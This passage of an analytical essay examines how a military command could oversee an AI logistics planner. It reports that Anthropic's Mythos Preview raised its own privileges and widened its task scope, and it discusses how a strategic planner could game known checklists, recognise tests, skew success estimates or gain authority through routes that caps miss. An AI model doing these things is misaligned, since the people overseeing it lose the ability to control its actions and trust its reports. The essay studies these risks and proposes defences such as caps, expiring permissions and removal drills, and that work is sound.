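A model can also pass a check it knows nothing about if its developer relies too heavily on that check to guide training. Anthropic calls this Goodharting, after the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. If a developer trains a model on an alignment test, the model may learn to do well only on that test. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the score improves can have the same effect. If a team tries 20 fixes that achieve nothing, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

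Anthropic responds by keeping three kinds of material separate. It doesn't use its outer checks (training monitoring, audits and monitoring of real use) to develop fixes. When one of these checks reveals a problem, staff write a small fixed test that recreates it and use that test to tune possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the checks nor the test.

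Anthropic used this method on Mythos Preview after early internal users saw the model raise its own privileges and widen the scope of its tasks without good reason. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this behaviour and designed them to differ from its tests. The environments gave no reward for finishing the task, so that the model would have no incentive to do the same thing more covertly. Any improvement in real use would then have to come from the model generalising what it learned in training.

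The separation isn't perfect. Staff act on what the outer checks find, so those findings still influence training. A technical error also gave the reward software access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes, which may have taught the model something about how its reasoning should look. Anthropic still rates the risk of overfitting as low. It is more troubling for a command that the most concerning early behaviour surfaced during complex internal work rather than in the company's tests.

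### Screening the training itself

Anthropic also looked for possible causes of power-seeking in the environments used to train Mythos Preview, before those causes could take effect. It checked whether each environment rewarded goals reaching far beyond the immediate task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. An early version of Mythos Preview read the details of each environment and scored it out of 100 on these criteria, and none scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored more than 5, along with the 0.3 percent that the model had failed to score, and found nothing concerning.

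This screening is useful evidence that the model was not directly rewarded for seeking power, but it has weaknesses. The scorer was a version of the model whose training was being checked, and Anthropic says it knows of no satisfactory precise definition of a narrow environment. The screening also examined environments one at a time. Anthropic warns in the same document that training examples can each look harmless and still teach something harmful together, and that rewards for long-term planning could in theory lead to power-seeking. It expects misalignment of that kind to be less severe, but checking environments one at a time leaves a gap similar to the one in plan-by-plan review.

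A military planner might do worse on such a screening. Its developer would probably train it on long campaigns in which better data and more vehicles help, so many of its training environments would score high for legitimate reasons. A command could ask the developer for the distribution of scores, preferably from another company's scorer, and for an explanation of the highest ones.

### An experiment that would take months

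No published experiment appears to track how an AI system's influence builds up over months. *SysAdmin* limits each run to 250 turns and calls for tests that span days or weeks. *PropensityBench* offers a choice between tools within a single scenario. Developers' records of real use cover longer periods and support the early-warning argument, but the published analyses count separate incidents and don't add up small changes in who decides what.

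An experiment that did this could run simulated headquarters for six months, each with its own officers and planner. An outside team would randomly assign each headquarters one of three planners: an ordinary model, a model with a hidden aim (such as favouring one contractor) and no knowledge of the checklist, or a model with the same aim that knew the checklist. Neither the officers nor the reviewers would know which planner a headquarters had. Reviewers would check every plan against the checklist's six questions, while the outside team measured what the checklist may miss: the planner's share of decisions, the time needed to replace it, how often officers gave up their own first choice, and which officers gained responsibilities.

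The difference in hit rate between the second and third planners would show how much less effective a checklist is against a planner that knows it. The ordinary planner would be just as important, because its duties would probably grow too, and that growth would give commands the baseline they need for a cumulative test.

Such an experiment would be expensive. The officers in one headquarters influence each other, so each headquarters counts as a single observation. If reviewers eventually flagged 80 percent of the planners that didn't know the list and 40 percent of those that did, the experiment would need about 23 headquarters of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 90 and 30 percent, about ten of each would be enough. AI models could play the officers in most of the headquarters and run through a year of plans in days. But simulated officers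 don't lose skills such as convoy scheduling over time, so some headquarters would need real people working for months.

Building the misaligned planners would also be difficult. Anthropic has tested its audits on deliberately misaligned models four times, so the approach is feasible, but in its experience small changes to normal training don't readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Officers who agreed to take part would know that something might be wrong with their planner, which would make them more alert than an ordinary staff. The planner might recognise the exercise and behave well for all six months. Using real orders and stock records from past operations would make that less likely. The outside team could also repeat the last month while suppressing the planner's internal representations of being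 tested, as Anthropic did in its audits, to see whether its plans changed.

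## Limiting authority whatever the planner intends

If planners can recognise tests, a command may never find out whether its own planner is strategic. A third position is that the command should limit how much authority any planner can hold instead of trying to infer intent from plans. The limits would apply to aligned planners too, so reviewers could enforce them without suspecting a particular planner.

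Cyber security agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took a similar view in May 2026. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the logistics command's planner. A command that wants to keep its planner needs limits that still allow useful work.

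### A cap on total authority

A cap limits authority gained in many small steps. Suppose the commander lets depots issue at most 35 percent of fuel without an officer's decision. In the earlier example, the share started at 20 percent and rose by 0.3 percentage points per plan, so the cap would stop the growth after about 50 plans. Unlike a cumulative test, a cap doesn't require reviewers to distinguish drift from ordinary variation.

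US troop caps show how a cap can fail. In 2016 the Obama administration limited American forces to 9,800 in Afghanistan and 5,262 in Iraq and Syria. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016) describes how the military maintained its capabilities by relying more on partner countries' troops, airpower, special forces, contractors and staff on temporary duty. The Congressional Research Service (2019) quotes General John Nicholson, the US commander in Afghanistan, as saying the military had to "substitute contractors for soldiers" to stay within the limit.

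The commanders had no hidden aim. They used whatever the cap didn't count because they had a job to do. GAO also reports that these substitutes strained special forces and shrank stocks of some weapons, so the caps probably still restrained the military somewhat.

The logistics command's cap would have a similar gap if it counted only fuel issued without an officer's decision, because it would miss fuel that officers issue on the planner's advice. The command could close much of this gap by counting every decision that follows the planner's advice, unless the officer wrote down the same choice before seeing the advice.

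Someone outside the planning staff should also keep the figures. In August 2017 the Pentagon announced that its troop count for Afghanistan would include people on short missions and temporary duty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Later that year it stopped publishing troop numbers for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It was still withholding them more than three years later (Peters, 2021, *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*).

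### Permissions that expire

An opinion article in Cyber Daily proposes giving every AI agent an "authority lease", which ends on a set date unless a named person renews it. This would limit both dependence and gradual gains in authority, because someone would have to reconsider each permission after the work and the staff had changed.

However, renewal can become a formality. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in the 1970s because presidents' emergency powers had continued for years without review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. The act ended the emergencies then in force, but *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the American watchdog group POGO, later counted more than 40 new ones. One dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, as a speaker points out in Dailymotion's *Gary Peters Leads Senate Homeland Security Committee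 Hearing On Emergency Powers*.

The president both uses emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, and Congress needs veto-proof majorities in both houses to end an emergency. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, describes a proposal under which an emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Each permission at the logistics command should likewise lapse unless it is renewed by someone whose own work doesn't depend on it.

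An activity can also continue after the permission for it has ended. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let American agencies collect foreigners' communications without a court order for each target, lapsed on 12 June 2026. Orders already issued under it remain valid until their own expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) cites lawmakers and aides who said that in March a court had approved a year of surveillance. A planner's permission could expire in June while standing orders based on it ran until December, so the permission's expiry date has to apply to those orders too.

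It is harder to let a permission lapse when people depend on it. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported a plan to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that senior Democrats were pushing for renewal before the new Congress took office. Expiry dates have still had some effect, because lawmakers have used each renewal to press for privacy reforms.

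Too many expiry dates would overwhelm reviewers. If a planner held 200 permissions and each lasted 90 days, reviewers would have to rule on roughly 800 renewals a year, or more than three every working day. They would probably examine each renewal more carefully if only the most important permissions expired so quickly.

### Exercises without the planner

Regular exercises without the planner address dependence that develops later. They show how long it would really take to remove the planner and give officers practice at planning.

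An exercise can give a falsely reassuring result if the command announces it in advance, holds it in a quiet week or lets officers reuse the planner's recent files. It also achieves little if nobody acts on a bad result, so the command could decide beforehand that the planner gets no new duties while its removal time is above, say, 20 days.

The exercises could reduce output considerably. If officers produced 30 percent less during an exercise and the command held four one-week exercises a year, it would lose 28 × 0.3, or 8.4, days of output. If the exercises kept the removal time at 15 days instead of 60, they would save 45 days of output whenever the command had to remove the planner. Counting output alone, they would be worthwhile if the chance of removal in a given year was above 8.4 ÷ 45, or about 19 percent. If one week a year worked equally well, the threshold would be about 5 percent.

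Removal may not be that unlikely, since the Pentagon ordered commanders to stop using Claude only eight months after Anthropic announced its defence contract. A day of lost output also does much less harm in a peacetime exercise than in a war.

There is little direct evidence on how well such exercises work for AI planners. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular tests of incident response plans, a way to restore an earlier version of the agent, and designs that keep part of a system working when another part fails. None of these measures shows whether officers can do the planning themselves.

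### A second planner

A second planner from another developer makes the command less dependent on the first by giving it a replacement. The second planner could also reveal selective advice by proposing options that the first left out. But it provides less protection if both planners make the same mistakes.

Engineers have tried this with ordinary software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that this happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes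 in the same hard places.

Failures in AI-written programs are also correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30 percent.

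Forecasts are closer to planning. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the correlation is built into the measure, because the same outcome enters every model's error. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

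*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. For these three models, that is only about 1.2.

Spiro's models are old, but newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. A command that buys the two best planners may therefore get two whose mistakes are unusually similar.

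It could choose a pair of models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, since texts that share more patterns compress better. After correcting for how often individual characters appeared, they found that the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

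These studies all measure shared mistakes, not shared aims. Suppose each planner has a 1 percent chance of being strategic. If these chances were independent, both would be strategic 0.01 percent of the time. If similar training made the second strategic in 20 percent of the cases where the first was, the figure would be 0.2 percent, which is 20 times higher but still a fifth of the risk that a single planner is strategic. The second planner would also need regular work, or the command's data and procedures would gradually become incompatible with it.

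### Separating advice from approval

American law has long separated military advice from command. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* gives the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, no executive authority and forbids it to act as an overall general staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff trace this ban to 1947. The U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* chapter ranks their chairman above every other officer but forbids the chairman to exercise military command.

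A similar rule at the logistics command would limit the planner's influence through human proxies. Officers who develop plans with the planner would not approve them, so an officer friendly to the planner could recommend a plan but not put it into effect. The planner would still have real authority unless the approver had another source of information, such as a second planner or a small staff of analysts. A command with few officers may struggle to provide either.

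The planner also must not decide which of its proposals need approval, since it could then avoid review by calling them routine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that system designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and that someone approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them.

### The price of a safer plan

Limiting a planner's authority can reduce the number of a command's operations that succeed. Suppose plan A succeeds 92 percent of the time and enlarges the planner's authority, while plan B succeeds 88 percent of the time and does not. Plan A yields 0.04 more successful operations on average. If there is a 1 percent chance that the planner is strategic and would use the extra authority to do harm equal to ten failed operations, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10, or 0.10 operations. This is more than the 0.04 gained, so plan B is better.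 If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.01 and plan A is better.

In general, plan B is better when the chance of misalignment is greater than the gain divided by the harm, which is 0.4 percent here. Nobody can currently measure a planner's chance of misalignment accurately enough to know whether it is above that figure.

| Extra harm, in failed operations | Chance of misalignment above which plan B is better |
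|---|---|
| 4 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.04% |

This calculation includes only the harm that the extra authority makes possible. If the command chose a plan like A 100 times, the gain would be 4 operations. If each choice added harm equal to ten failed operations, the expected loss at a 1 percent chance would be 10 operations. If the total harm stayed at ten however often the command chose such plans, the expected loss would be only 0.10. A cap is therefore most useful just below the level where more authority would greatly increase the possible harm, for example because officers could no longer reverse a bad decision in time.

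The planner may also have supplied the success estimates. If plan B's actual success rate is 91 percent, plan A gains only 0.01 operations, and a 0.1 percent chance of misalignment is enough to cancel that gain. A strategic planner that favored plan A would have a reason to understate plan B's chances. The command would rarely find out, because it never sees the result of the plan it rejects. Even if it tried both kinds of plan, it would need about 880 operations of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 88 and 92 percent.

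A second planner's estimates would help only if its errors differed from the first's. Spiro's models all overestimated how often the answer to a question would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Overestimating both plans equally would leave the 4-point gap between them unchanged, but an error only 4 points larger for one plan could erase it.

### Better plans and faster rivals

Sometimes the better plan does need the authority. General Carter Ham, a former head of US Africa Command, objected to troop caps on similar grounds in Stars and Stripes' *Lawmakers question Iraq and Afghanistan troop caps, use of contractors*, saying priorities go wrong when activities are based on a number instead of the mission. A rigid cap would force the command to choose plan B even when the planner was almost certainly aligned.

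The command could instead allow temporary exceptions. If plan A needed the planner to reroute convoys overnight without waiting for an officer, the commander could grant that permission for ten days. If the time limit reduced the possible harm from ten failed operations to two, the expected loss at a 1 percent chance of misalignment would fall to 0.02 failed operations, and plan A would be the better choice. Every exception would still have to count towards the total, or repeated exceptions would let the planner exceed the cap.

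Another objection is that rivals in wartime may not accept the same limits. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, argued in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). He may have meant "imperfect alignment" to cover more than misaligned AI systems. The Department of War (2026) memo also gave each military department and combatant command 30 days to pick at least three AI projects to accelerate. The U.S. Navy wants its own AI strategy to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". That may save time, but a unit that judges only its own risks can't see how much authority a planner has gained across all units.

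Competition can make plan A the better choice by making the safer plan B less effective. If a faster enemy reduced plan B's chance of success to 80 percent and left plan A's at 92, plan A would gain 0.12 operations, more than the expected loss of 0.10. But war could also increase the harm a strategic planner could do. If that harm doubled to 20 failed operations, the expected loss would be 0.20, and plan B would be better again. A rival that gave its own planner unlimited authority would run the same kind of risk, so its lack of limits would not be purely an advantage.

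Rivals could agree to limit their planners, but each would struggle to check what happened inside the other's headquarters. A command that limits its own planner can reduce the resulting disadvantage by choosing limits that cause little delay in a crisis. In peacetime, it can hold exercises, prepare a second planner, and decide who may approve an urgent exception.

### Whether limits are a new published list

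A planner that knows the limits could look for influence they don't cover, just as it could with a checklist. The troop caps had this weakness, since commanders stayed within them by using people who weren't counted. Expiry dates and approval rules are especially vulnerable, because a planner could comply with all of them and still gain influence through officers who willingly renew its permissions and accept its advice.

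Unlike flags, a cap on outcomes limits the planner's influence however the planner gained it. Suppose a planner could gain control of fuel decisions by ten routes, and flags cover seven. The planner could use any of the other three, and the flags would not limit how much control it gained. If the command instead capped the planner's effective share of fuel decisions at 35 percent, control gained by any of the ten routes would count towards that limit. A planner that stayed just under the cap would have no more control over fuel than the commander had agreed to accept.

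The cap covers only the outcomes a command chooses to measure. A planner limited to 35 percent of fuel decisions could still gain influence over repairs, or over which options the commander sees. The command would have to list the outcomes that matter, and that list could also have gaps. But there are probably far fewer important kinds of decision at a headquarters than ways to influence those decisions, and the commander already knows most of the important kinds.

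Reviewers would need to measure the planner's share regularly. They could pick decisions of every kind at random and trace who proposed each option, who changed it and whether an officer had independently reached the same choice. If the true share were near 35 percent, a sample of about 350 decisions would usually give an estimate within 5 percentage points. Reviewers would therefore need to set their working limit nearer 30 percent to be reasonably sure of keeping the true share below 35.
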